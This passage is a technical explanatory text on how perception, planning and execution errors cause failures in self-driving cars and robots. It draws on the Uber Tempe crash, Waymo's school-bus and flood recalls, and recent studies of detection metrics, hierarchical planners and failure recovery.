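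The limit is 0.75 seconds, and impact speed rises steeply beyond it. At 0.8 seconds the impact speed is already 3 metres per second, because braking removes most of a car's speed in the last few metres. Computing time, which a later section covers, counts towards the same limit.

A wrong speed can do as much damage as a delay. Kaul and colleagues give the braking that a car needs to avoid an object at distance R, when it closes at speed Δv and reacts after a time t:

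a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

With a stationary object at 30 metres and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the required deceleration is 5 metres per second squared. If perception wrongly reports that the object is moving away at 5 metres per second, the formula gives 2 metres per second squared. The planner then brakes at less than half the necessary rate, and the error may not become apparent until the vehicle has covered much of the distance.

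### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system did almost second by second. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, approached at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

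Uber's software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" got no goal, and the system assumed it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, though the system could forecast a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

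| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane | None |
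| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The classification error thus led to an error in predicted motion. Her positions over several seconds showed her moving sideways across the lanes, but the system discarded that history each time it changed her label. The lost history can't fully explain the error, though, because the label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact and the forecast still had her travelling along the next lane. The system apparently gave more weight to the goal it associated with that class than to a second of movement that contradicted it. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

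The planner's handling of emergencies was the second part of the failure. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Because its engineers worried about violent braking for false alarms, the system then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

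A rough calculation shows how much each part mattered. Within Uber's own limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. A correct forecast as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact would still have left enough room to stop. When the system recognised the danger at 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Even with a 0.3-second delay in the brakes, full braking at that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 20.

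The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

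According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software after the crash to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when a crash is unavoidable. Uber replayed the sensor data through the new version and reported that it classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

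### Why average detection scores mislead

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false ones it reports. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines this with average errors in properties such as position and speed. Both scores give every object the same weight. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

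These scores do correlate with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for NDS. Combining NDS with the paper's own measure raises the correlation to 0.93. That measure checks whether the reported box covers the side of the object facing the car and lies no farther away than the real object. Ordinary scores treat a box that is too close the same as one that is too far away, although the first makes the car cautious and the second makes it brake late.

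Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, trained a detector at the self-driving company QCraft for 15 rounds and scored each version. NDS tended to keep rising until the end, while two measures based on what the planner did with the detections showed no significant improvement after the seventh round, because the later training had made the detector better at things the planner didn't need.

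### Weighing an error by the manoeuvre it causes

Li and Yang's own measure assumes a planner that gives each possible action a utility and picks the action with the highest expected value. Call the best action in the true scene a*, and some alternative a. With the true scene p, the planner prefers a* by a certain margin. With the perceived scene q, the margin changes by

Δξ = [EU(q, a*) − EU(q, a)] − [EU(p, a*) − EU(p, a)]

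where EU is expected utility. The score for an error is the lowest Δξ over all alternatives, so it records the largest loss of preference for the right action.

Li and Yang illustrate this with a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide, where a cone stands 2 to 3 metres to one side of the centre line. Driving on has a penalty of 10 if the cone is within 1 metre of the centre line and 0 otherwise. Stopping hard always has a penalty of 5. In the true scene, driving on is therefore better by 5. If perception places the cone 0 to 1 metre from the centre line, a position error of 2 metres, stopping is better by 5. If perception places it 2 to 3 metres out on the opposite side, the error is 5 metres, but driving on is still better by 5. Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes this margin planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant.

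An earlier measure, called PKL, compares the plan the car makes from its detections with the plan it would make from the true scene. Li and Yang object that the size of the difference can be a poor guide to danger, since a car may safely take a long detour around a cone that isn't there, or move slightly to one side and hit a real one. They collected 258 pairs of scenes in which their measure and another ranked the errors differently, and asked ten drivers which error was worse. The drivers' choices matched the new measure in 82 percent of the pairs where it differed from NDS and 61 percent of those where it differed from PKL. This is decent evidence against NDS and weaker evidence against PKL, though it rests on drivers' judgments of severity rather than crash data.

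A car driving at 14 metres per second that brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared needs about 30 metres to stop. Li and Yang's measure rates a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20, because the car would hit the nearer obstacle even if perception had detected it. The measure therefore identifies the errors that decide whether a crash happens. But braking for the obstacle at 20 metres would still have reduced the impact speed by more than a third. If the planner's utility function gives little credit for a slower crash, the measure will undervalue that reduction, as Uber's emergency rule did. Scores also depend on the planner, so an engineer can't compare scores from cars with different planners.

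Kaul and colleagues avoid this dependence by using only the physics of braking and steering. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed during the miss. For a false object, they multiply the average unnecessary braking by the time the object persisted to get the speed lost. Their third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. In one recording, a false object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but the speed loss added up to 7.2 metres per second.

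Under these measures, 65 to 93 percent of the errors that three perception systems made on two public datasets fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The measures also changed the ranking of detectors. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT reported fewer false cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and caused about 50 percent more speed loss in total. The third system, BEVFusion, reported only 3,440 false cars but missed more real ones than either of the others.

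The share of errors that matter is probably even smaller, because the method checks only whether two vehicles could physically meet and ignores lanes. About 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the recorded car's path. The speed losses shouldn't be taken literally either. The worst false object scored a loss of 200 metres per second, which is impossible for a road car, because the recorded car never slowed down for it. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find cases worth examining, not to certify safety.

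Another approach judges a missed object by how severe a collision with it would be, without considering the manoeuvre. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a system's score by 0.9 if hitting the missed object would have almost no effect, and by 0 if it would probably kill someone.

Engineers can also use such weights to improve perception. Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a jointly trained driving network, with a penalty that weighted the near side of each object more heavily. Its rate of planned collisions on nuScenes fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs, while its NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. Choosing the version with the higher NDS would therefore have meant choosing the one with more planned collisions. However, the collision rates are open-loop, so they have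 the problems with recorded drives described in the previous section.

The planner can even direct perception while the car is driving. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first run a detector on a small, low-resolution image. Their program then inserts hypothetical objects into the scene, one at a time, and notes where one would change the planner's action. It examines those areas at high resolution, along with the detections that the current action depends on. Checking those detections is necessary to catch false objects. If a false object has already triggered the hardest braking, no additional object can make the car brake harder, so inserting hypothetical objects identifies no areas to examine and the false alarm persists.

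With a simple braking controller, this method chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. In closed-loop simulation on 155 routes, it braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per drive, compared with 3.97 for full high-resolution detection. It also missed slightly fewer situations that required braking, 0.28 per drive compared with 0.33. On recorded drives, however, it detected somewhat fewer of these situations than full detection. The results suggest that a planner often does better with less information if it still gets the information it needs.

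### Passing uncertainty to the planner

Uber's software acted on one label at a time. When the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", the forecast changed too, even if the evidence had barely changed. If perception had instead passed on probabilities, such as 45 percent vehicle and 40 percent bicycle, a small change in the evidence could have changed the forecast only slightly.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps a car to drive. It compares two prediction networks with almost the same design. Trajectron++ receives the positions and motion of nearby road users, and HAICU also receives the probability of each class. The researchers trained both on a dataset that includes these probabilities and connected each to the same planner. They ran closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a planning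 benchmark in which other vehicles react to the car. A simple baseline assumed that every vehicle would keep its current velocity.

| Eight-second forecasts on nuPlan | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error of the best of five forecasts | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
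| Closed-loop driving score (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The planner drove best with HAICU's forecasts, although they were the least accurate. With three-second forecasts, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ was smaller (0.72 against 0.64) and could have been due to chance. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole forecast distribution matters more to this kind of planner than the accuracy of the forecast's best guess. They measure that quality mainly by negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened.

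The results support this only in part. The constant-velocity baseline had by far the worst likelihood but still led to better driving than Trajectron++, so neither accuracy nor likelihood predicts the order of the driving scores. HAICU's advantage in calibration is also doubtful. Its calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, was the same as Trajectron++'s at eight seconds and slightly worse at three. Most importantly, HAICU was trained to use class probabilities, but nuPlan contains none, so the closed-loop test can't show how passing them on during a drive would affect the driving.

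The planner in this study shows clearly why calibration matters. It treats another vehicle's future position as a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and keeps out of the region where

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β

plus a margin for the size of the vehicles. For a region that should contain the other vehicle's centre 95 percent of the time, β is 5.99. If the stated standard deviation is s times the true one in every direction, the region actually contains the centre with probability

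1 − 0.05^(s²)

| Stated ÷ true standard deviation | Actual coverage of a "95%" region | Area compared with the correct region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.999% | 4 times |
| 1 | 95% | The same |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.64 times |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.25 times |

If the forecast standard deviation is half the true value, the other vehicle will therefore be outside the supposed safety region 47 percent of the time. The chance of a collision is lower, since the vehicle may be on the far side of the region or well away from the car. But the planner receives no indication that its margin has shrunk. In an extreme case, Uber's system predicted that an "other" object would stay at a single point, even though an object of unknown class could move in more ways than any other.

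Too much uncertainty also causes problems, because a planner that must avoid four times the area will often wait when it could go. Shah and colleagues tested this by multiplying HAICU's covariances by different factors. A factor of one quarter halves the standard deviation, as in the last row of the table, yet the driving score rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76. The network had been underconfident, so shrinking its regions removed excess caution. The car made 70 percent of the expert driver's progress along the route instead of 60, but its average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Multiplying the covariances by five lowered the score to 0.64. The small gain from shrinking them could be due to chance, and the same change to an already overconfident network would have removed a margin that the car needed.

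## How a planning error reaches execution

A car can have an accurate scene model and perfectly good brakes and still drive past a stopped school bus. Between perception and the brakes, the agent has to choose an action and carry it out, and this can go wrong in four ways:

- The planner applies a wrong rule, or ranks its rules in the wrong order, and the executor carries out the bad plan well.
- The planner sets a subgoal that the executor can't reach, such as gripping a box that has no room beside it for the gripper.
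- The planner sets a good subgoal, but the subgoal has almost no effect on what the executor does.
- The executor fails and no report of the failure reaches the planner, so the rest of the plan goes ahead as if the step had worked.

### The school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such a bus but set off too early. Waymo reported the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

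The cars had an older feature that made them move on if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. According to Waymo, the feature did not cause the problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the planner sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule against blocking then took priority over the rule to wait.

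The ranking of the two rules was a dormant fault, and the new predictions activated it. The cars stopped or slowed for the bus, so perception had detected it, and nothing was wrong with the motors. The recall report does not state whether the new predictions were better or worse on average. If they were better, a test of the prediction step alone could have shown only an improvement, because the weakness was in a rule that used the predictions.

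The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these incidents. Between November 5 and 17, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

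By then NHTSA was already investigating. It noted that a driverless Waymo in Atlanta had passed a school bus's extended stop arm near students who were getting off. A week after the update was complete, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, more than Waymo's 12 citations nationwide, so either many passes went without a citation or some had another cause.

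The update did not end the incidents. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. One of these happened in Austin in January 2026, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the car had received help from a remote human operator.

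Saying that "most" incidents came after the update can mislead, because the later period was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the query came nearly a year after it. Even without the summer holidays, the later period is more than four times as long, so incidents per school day could have fallen by three-quarters and most would still have come after the update. The total number of incidents would help, but it is hidden in the public filing, as the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo has replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March, as *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports, but citations are a weak measure because police have to learn of a pass before they can issue one.

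NHTSA has not reached a finding, and the cause of the later incidents is not yet known. The same two rules may still conflict in situations the update did not cover, or a different fault may produce the same behaviour even if Waymo completely repaired the original one.

### Flood water

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a simpler error. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going.

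As far as the recall report shows, this car kept going because its response to the water was too weak, not because a competing rule pushed it forward. Slowing down is often a sensible response to an uncertain detection, since it gives the sensors time for a better look and causes little delay if the water turns out to be a puddle. But if the doubt remains, the car eventually has to stop, because slowing down alone won't keep it out of deep water. According to the report, entering deep water can cause loss of control.

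The weakness was also much older than the one in the school-bus case. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the failure didn't depend on a recent update, only on a certain combination of road and weather.

Waymo changed the planner's priorities to address the bus problem. On the day of the flood incident, it limited where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads when flood risk was higher. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. The interim measure doesn't change what a car would do on a flooded road, so it depends on Waymo anticipating where the water will be.

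### When an abstract plan can always be refined

In both recalls the executor could do what the planner asked, but often it can't. Suppose a robot plans a route from the kitchen through the hall to the office, and leaves the movements inside each room for later. If the office door is locked, no detailed planning will make that route work, and the robot has to go back to the upper level and plan another.

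In 1991 the computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang described the condition under which a planner never has to go back like this, and called it the downward refinement property. Take any problem that has a solution. The property holds if

for every abstract plan A that solves the abstract problem, there is a detailed plan C that solves the real problem and refines A

where "refines" means that C keeps all of A's steps in their order and only adds detail. A planner can then commit to the first abstract plan it finds. The property fails as soon as the abstract description omits something that can make a step impossible, as the room-level map omits the lock.

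*Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (Cuzzocrea, Iannotti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a robot's performance can suffer when its planner lacks information about gripper clearance and reach. The two-armed robot, CENTAURO, had to fetch objects from clutter. One version of its planner, a vision-language model, received only relations such as "on top of" and "right of". Another also received information on whether the gripper had enough room at each side of each object and whether the arm could reach that side. Each scenario had 20 runs.

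| Scenario | Success with relations only | Success with room and reach added |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stacked on the target | 100% | 100% |
| Bottles standing on a box | 70% | 90% |
| Boxes beside the target | 0% | 75% |
| Obstacles include a fragile box | 0% | 70% |
| Long task with many steps | 0% | 35% |

The relation "on top of" is enough for the planner to work out which box in a stack to move first, but "right of" doesn't give the width of the gap between side-by-side boxes. The simpler planner therefore sent the gripper straight to a box it couldn't grip, and failed in all 60 runs of the last three scenarios. It could replan after each failure, but it had no new information about the gap.

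Getting the additional facts limits which objects the system can handle. It needs a computer model of each object to estimate its position, and the robot must be able to grip the object by two opposite sides. The long task also shows that information about room and reach doesn't guarantee a good plan, let alone a good grip.

### Replacing a layer with the right answer

If a robot with a separate planner and executor fails, either could be responsible. Oracle substitution tests this by replacing one layer's output with the correct answer and running the task again. Let S(P, E) be the success rate with planner P and executor E, and let P* be a planner that is always right. Then

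gain from correct plans = S(P*, E) − S(P, E)

and the remaining failures, 1 − S(P*, E), happen despite correct plans.

The gains from fixing each layer separately don't sum to the gain from fixing both. Suppose a task needs both layers to be right, the planner is right 60 percent of the time, and the executor, independently, is right 50 percent of the time. The agent then succeeds in 30 percent of tasks. A perfect planner would raise this by 20 percentage points and a perfect executor by 30, but perfecting both would raise it by 70. A small gain from correct plans may therefore mean only that the executor is too weak to carry them out.

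In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used the method on an agent that plans with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The agent had to push a T-shaped block in a simulator until the scene matched a goal image. The original agent, which had no upper planning layer, succeeded 94.0 percent of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, but only 52.7 percent at 50 steps. When the researchers added a planner that chose subgoals along the way and left the original agent unchanged as the executor, success at 50 steps fell to 38.7 percent.

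They then gave the executor correct subgoals, taken from later moments in recorded solutions, and success rose to 73.3 percent. The executor could evidently do much more than the planner's subgoals allowed.

The planner's search explains most of the problem. It tried sequences of two large moves and kept those whose predicted final state was closest to the goal, without checking whether the halfway point was sensible. Predictions from the chosen moves had about a twentieth of the error of predictions from the recorded moves at the end (0.011 against 0.216), but over four times the error at the halfway point (0.347 against 0.081). When the researchers turned these halfway subgoals back into images, the images were blurred and did not match positions the block could reach. The subgoals were therefore not part of a valid alternative route and were of little use to the executor.

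Restricting the search to moves similar to those in the training data raised success at 50 steps to 48.7 percent. The model was small, and Caselli and colleagues note that a larger system with the same kind of hierarchy does considerably better on this task.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 145 simulated tasks with between one and ten subgoals each, gives almost the opposite result. Its planners are large vision-language models that write subgoals such as "put the carrot on the plate". The executor is a smaller learned policy that turns camera images and a short instruction into arm movements. Without a planner, the policy completed 85.4 percent of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9 percent with two and none with five.

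The best models divided the instructions into exactly the right subgoals 93.1 percent of the time. With such a planner and a visual check after each attempt, the system completed about 25 percent of all tasks. When the benchmark supplied correct subgoals and perfect information about when each was complete, success rose only to 29.6 percent. Scripted programs had already completed every layout, so workable detailed plans existed, but the policy often couldn't find or carry them out.

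Replacing the executor helped more. PSP-Agent, which used the same vision-language model with hand-built movement routines, completed 40.1 percent of tasks. GPT-Policy, which lets GPT-6 Astra choose one routine at a time, completed 62.0 percent. The comparison somewhat favors these two systems over the learned policy, because in simulation they received perfect depth images, which a real robot doesn't have.

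### The same test on websites

Agents that use websites divide the work in the same way, but they click and type instead of moving an arm. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) scored planning and execution separately on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. They gave language models plans based on human experts' annotations to carry out. GPT-5 nano completed every step in 38.5 percent of tasks and met the user's request in 36.4 percent. The two other models managed 29.2 and 17.3 percent.

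These were small models from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the kinds of errors they made are more useful. GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2 percent of the time, and its jumps to a specific web address led to pages that didn't exist 32 percent of the time.

The form of the executor's output also mattered. When the executor had to name both an action and its target, 34 percent of its actions were invalid, for example because the button didn't exist, compared with only 2 percent when it chose from a numbered list of valid actions. Aghzal and colleagues warn that the list partly hides the problem, since an uncertain executor then makes an arbitrary but valid choice. They suggest giving the executor a way to signal uncertainty instead of forcing it to act.

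The model's own plans, written in ordinary language, averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 for the human plans. Many of the additional steps were useless, but some helped. When the model's plan split a human step that the executor couldn't carry out into smaller ones, the step became workable in 68 percent of cases. A plan that is ideal for a person may be too coarse for a particular executor, so even a human plan is an imperfect oracle.

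### A plan that makes no difference

Both robot studies replaced bad subgoals with good ones. This reveals little if the executor hardly uses its subgoals, so *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) erased the plan instead.

One planner wrote a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. On a real two-armed robot, it took 1.1 seconds to write a plan for about half a second of movement, so the arms stood still 71 percent of the time. A faster method of writing plans cut that time to an eighth. But replacing every target position with the arm's current position left success on a set of long simulated tasks unchanged at 91.0 percent, so the robot had been waiting for target positions it didn't need.

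The executor could work without the targets because it also received the camera images and the instruction. In the training demonstrations, the images and instruction were usually enough to determine the right movement, so training did little to make the network use the targets as well.

The obvious repair, feeding the target into every layer of the executor's network, failed badly. The distance from the arm to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements that the executor has to learn, so the network could do well in training by dividing up that distance while making little use of the images. Xie and colleagues then added random noise to the targets during training, sometimes removed them, and limited their influence to the early, coarse part of computing each movement.

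| How the executor receives the target | Change in movement after erasing the target | Response to a different camera image | Success | Success lost by erasing the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one more input | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| In every layer | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| In every layer, with noise and limits | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The first percentage compares the change with the executor's ordinary random variation, and the second is scaled so that the top row equals 100 percent. An executor can also follow its plan too closely. The executor in the middle row used the targets far more than the others did and failed most tasks because it no longer corrected its movements by sight.

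Each version was trained only once. On the real robot, the final version succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 before, and that difference could be due to chance. The zero in the top row is harder to dismiss because it comes from 500 paired simulations and is consistent with the tiny change in movement.

### Why the studies blame different layers

Taken at face value, these results place the weak point variously in the planner, the executor and the connection between them. They are compatible because each study paired a different planner with a different executor. Caselli and colleagues paired a small, newly trained planner with an executor that was already good at short distances. LADDER used some of the strongest available models as planners for a policy that had learned only short tasks.

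The form of the subgoal also affects which layer a failure is attributed to. "Put the carrot on the plate" is easy for a planner to get right, partly because it leaves difficult decisions, such as where to grip the carrot, to the executor. A subgoal that describes a whole future scene in learned numbers specifies more of these details, so the planner can make more mistakes. If LADDER's planners also had to specify the grip, some execution failures would presumably be counted as planning failures, even though the robot performed no better or worse.

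The third difference is what the executor receives besides the plan. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the executor had the images, the instruction and training on the same tasks, so the plan mostly repeated what it could already infer. The waypoints might matter more on an unfamiliar task, but the study doesn't test this. It makes sense to run the erasure test before oracle substitution, since correct plans can't help much if plans don't affect what the executor does.

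### Failures that never reach the planner

Many current robots don't follow Gat's rule that a controller must always detect its own failures. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four learned policies on a cheap robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks. They recorded a "state mismatch" when the robot misjudged the situation and carried on, for instance by moving its empty gripper to the box after failing to pick up the object.

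This occurred in 46 percent of the failed attempts with the best policy, π0.5, and in 98 percent with the worst, ACT. After an error, π0.5 recovered 8 of 26 times and ACT 2 of 31 times. These policies have no separate planner, so the missing report should have passed from one step to the next inside a single network. The percentages somewhat overstate how often failures go unreported, because the category also includes misunderstandings of the scene that didn't begin with a failed movement.

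LADDER measures the problem in systems with a separate planner. Its simplest versions moved to the next subgoal after a fixed time, or when the gripper opened after holding an object. An opening gripper shows that an attempt has ended but not that it worked. In the versions without a check, between 33 and 43 percent of subgoals failed because the system moved on too early and never came back. When a vision-language model checked the camera image, that share fell to 3.4 percent.

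Yet the success rate for whole tasks rose only from 21.7 to 25.0 percent. The planner now received a signal when a step had failed, but it could only rerun the same policy, which often failed again.

The checks also make mistakes. The model that LADDER used recognised 97 percent of unfinished subgoals as unfinished, but only 59 percent of finished ones as finished. This bias is reasonable for a robot putting vegetables on plates, since a false "unfinished" wastes time and a false "finished" usually makes the task fail. It would be bad for an agent that sends payments, because repeating a finished step does real damage.

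### Retry, replanning and escalation

An agent that detects a failure can retry the step, make a new plan, or pass the problem to a higher layer or a person.

| Response | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A chance failure, such as a slipping grip | A subgoal that is impossible or wrong |
| Retry with a small change | A subgoal slightly out of place, or a poor choice of grip | A subgoal that is wrong altogether |
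| Replanning | A plan that no longer fits the scene | A planner whose model or rules are wrong |
| Escalation | A problem that needs information or authority the layer lacks | A mistake shared by the layer above |

A plain retry takes the least computation. CENTAURO's full system classifies each failure before responding. If the step made progress, the robot repeats it. If the choice of arm, contact or side seems to be at fault, the robot changes that and tries again. It makes a new plan only if neither applies. When the robot failed to grip a bottle, the full system averaged 1.1 model queries per failure, compared with 3 for a version that always replanned, and both versions succeeded in 90 percent of runs. When the scene had changed, the full system nearly always had to replan too, so it saved almost no queries.

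Stadler Kurtz, Prentice and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Deployment of a Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Multiagent Planning System*, give an outdoor example of retrying with a small change. Their two wheeled robots followed a map of waypoints the researchers had drawn by hand from overhead images, and a waypoint could end up in a bush beside the road. At first, a robot sent to such a waypoint reported a failure to the team's planner. The researchers then had each robot try four more points, half a metre away in each direction, before reporting a failure. They write that this reduced catastrophic failures, but they give no before-and-after count.

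Moving half a metre can free a robot from a bush but can't get it past a blocked road. When a road was blocked, the robot reported this to a central planner, which chose new routes for both robots. This is escalation as well as replanning, since only the central planner had both robots' routes and observations. Sometimes a robot got stuck at a car or a bush, and a person briefly steered it by remote control. Escalation also depends on an accurate report. The researchers had to end five trials early. Four involved failures of local navigation, and in the fifth a robot had wrongly judged whether a route was passable.

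Retrying uses up time even when it does no other harm. LADDER's systems often failed to reach later subgoals because they kept retrying an earlier one, and in half of the failed runs they completed nothing after the first 28 percent of the available time. The number of attempts worth making depends on whether each one has a fresh chance of success, which depends on how errors change over time.

Replanning too often can also do harm. In the block-pushing task, Caselli and colleagues compared an agent that regularly chose new subgoals with one that chose them once and worked through the list. Keeping the original list succeeded more often at 50 steps (64.0 percent against 48.7) but less often at 75 steps (22.0 percent against 32.7). They suggest that new subgoals disrupt a good plan at medium distances, while at longer distances the first plan isn't accurate enough to keep.

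On websites, a single round of replanning clearly helped. Aghzal and colleagues found that the new plans resembled the human plans less than the original plans did, but the executor completed more of their steps. The agent had explored the site by then, so the new plan could account for what was there. CENTAURO's simpler planner also replanned after every failure, but it still failed every time when boxes were side by side, because its description of the scene could not represent the width of a gap.

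None of these responses would have helped at the school bus, because they all start when a step doesn't go as planned, and Waymo's cars set off exactly as planned. The company found the first case by monitoring its fleet and began installing the repair six weeks later.

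## How errors grow or fade over time

A retry or a new plan helps only if it comes before the error has done its damage. How quickly the damage happens depends on the feedback loop between the agent and its surroundings. Each action changes what the agent senses next, so an error can lead the agent to correct it or to make a bigger one.

Suppose a car is a distance e from the centre of its lane. In each step the loop multiplies that distance by a factor ρ, and a new error of 1 centimetre comes on top:

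e_next = ρ × e + 1 cm

The same small errors have different effects depending on ρ. If ρ is 0.8, steering removes a fifth of the deviation in each step and the car never strays more than 5 centimetres. If ρ is 1, old errors persist, and after 100 steps the car is a metre off. If ρ is 1.05, the formula gives 26 metres after 100 steps, so the car would have left the road long before. Alfred, the wall-following robot that lost its sonar echo and turned further toward the wall, is an example of the third case.

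### Designing the estimator and the controller apart

Control theory has a special case in which separate layers are provably the best design. Let x be the state of a system, u the command and y the measurement, with

x_next = A x + B u + w

y = C x + v

where A, B and C are known matrices and w and v are Gaussian noise. The aim is to keep the squares of the deviation and of the control effort small. The separation principle states that the best controller then consists of two parts that engineers can design independently. One is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining a prediction from the model with each new measurement. The other is the regulator that would be best if the state were known exactly, and it simply treats the estimate as the truth.

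The principle works because the controller can't make the estimate worse. If L is the strength with which the filter corrects itself, the estimation error e follows

e_next = (A − LC) e + noise

The command u cancels out because it moves the real and predicted states by the same amount, which doesn't change the difference between them.

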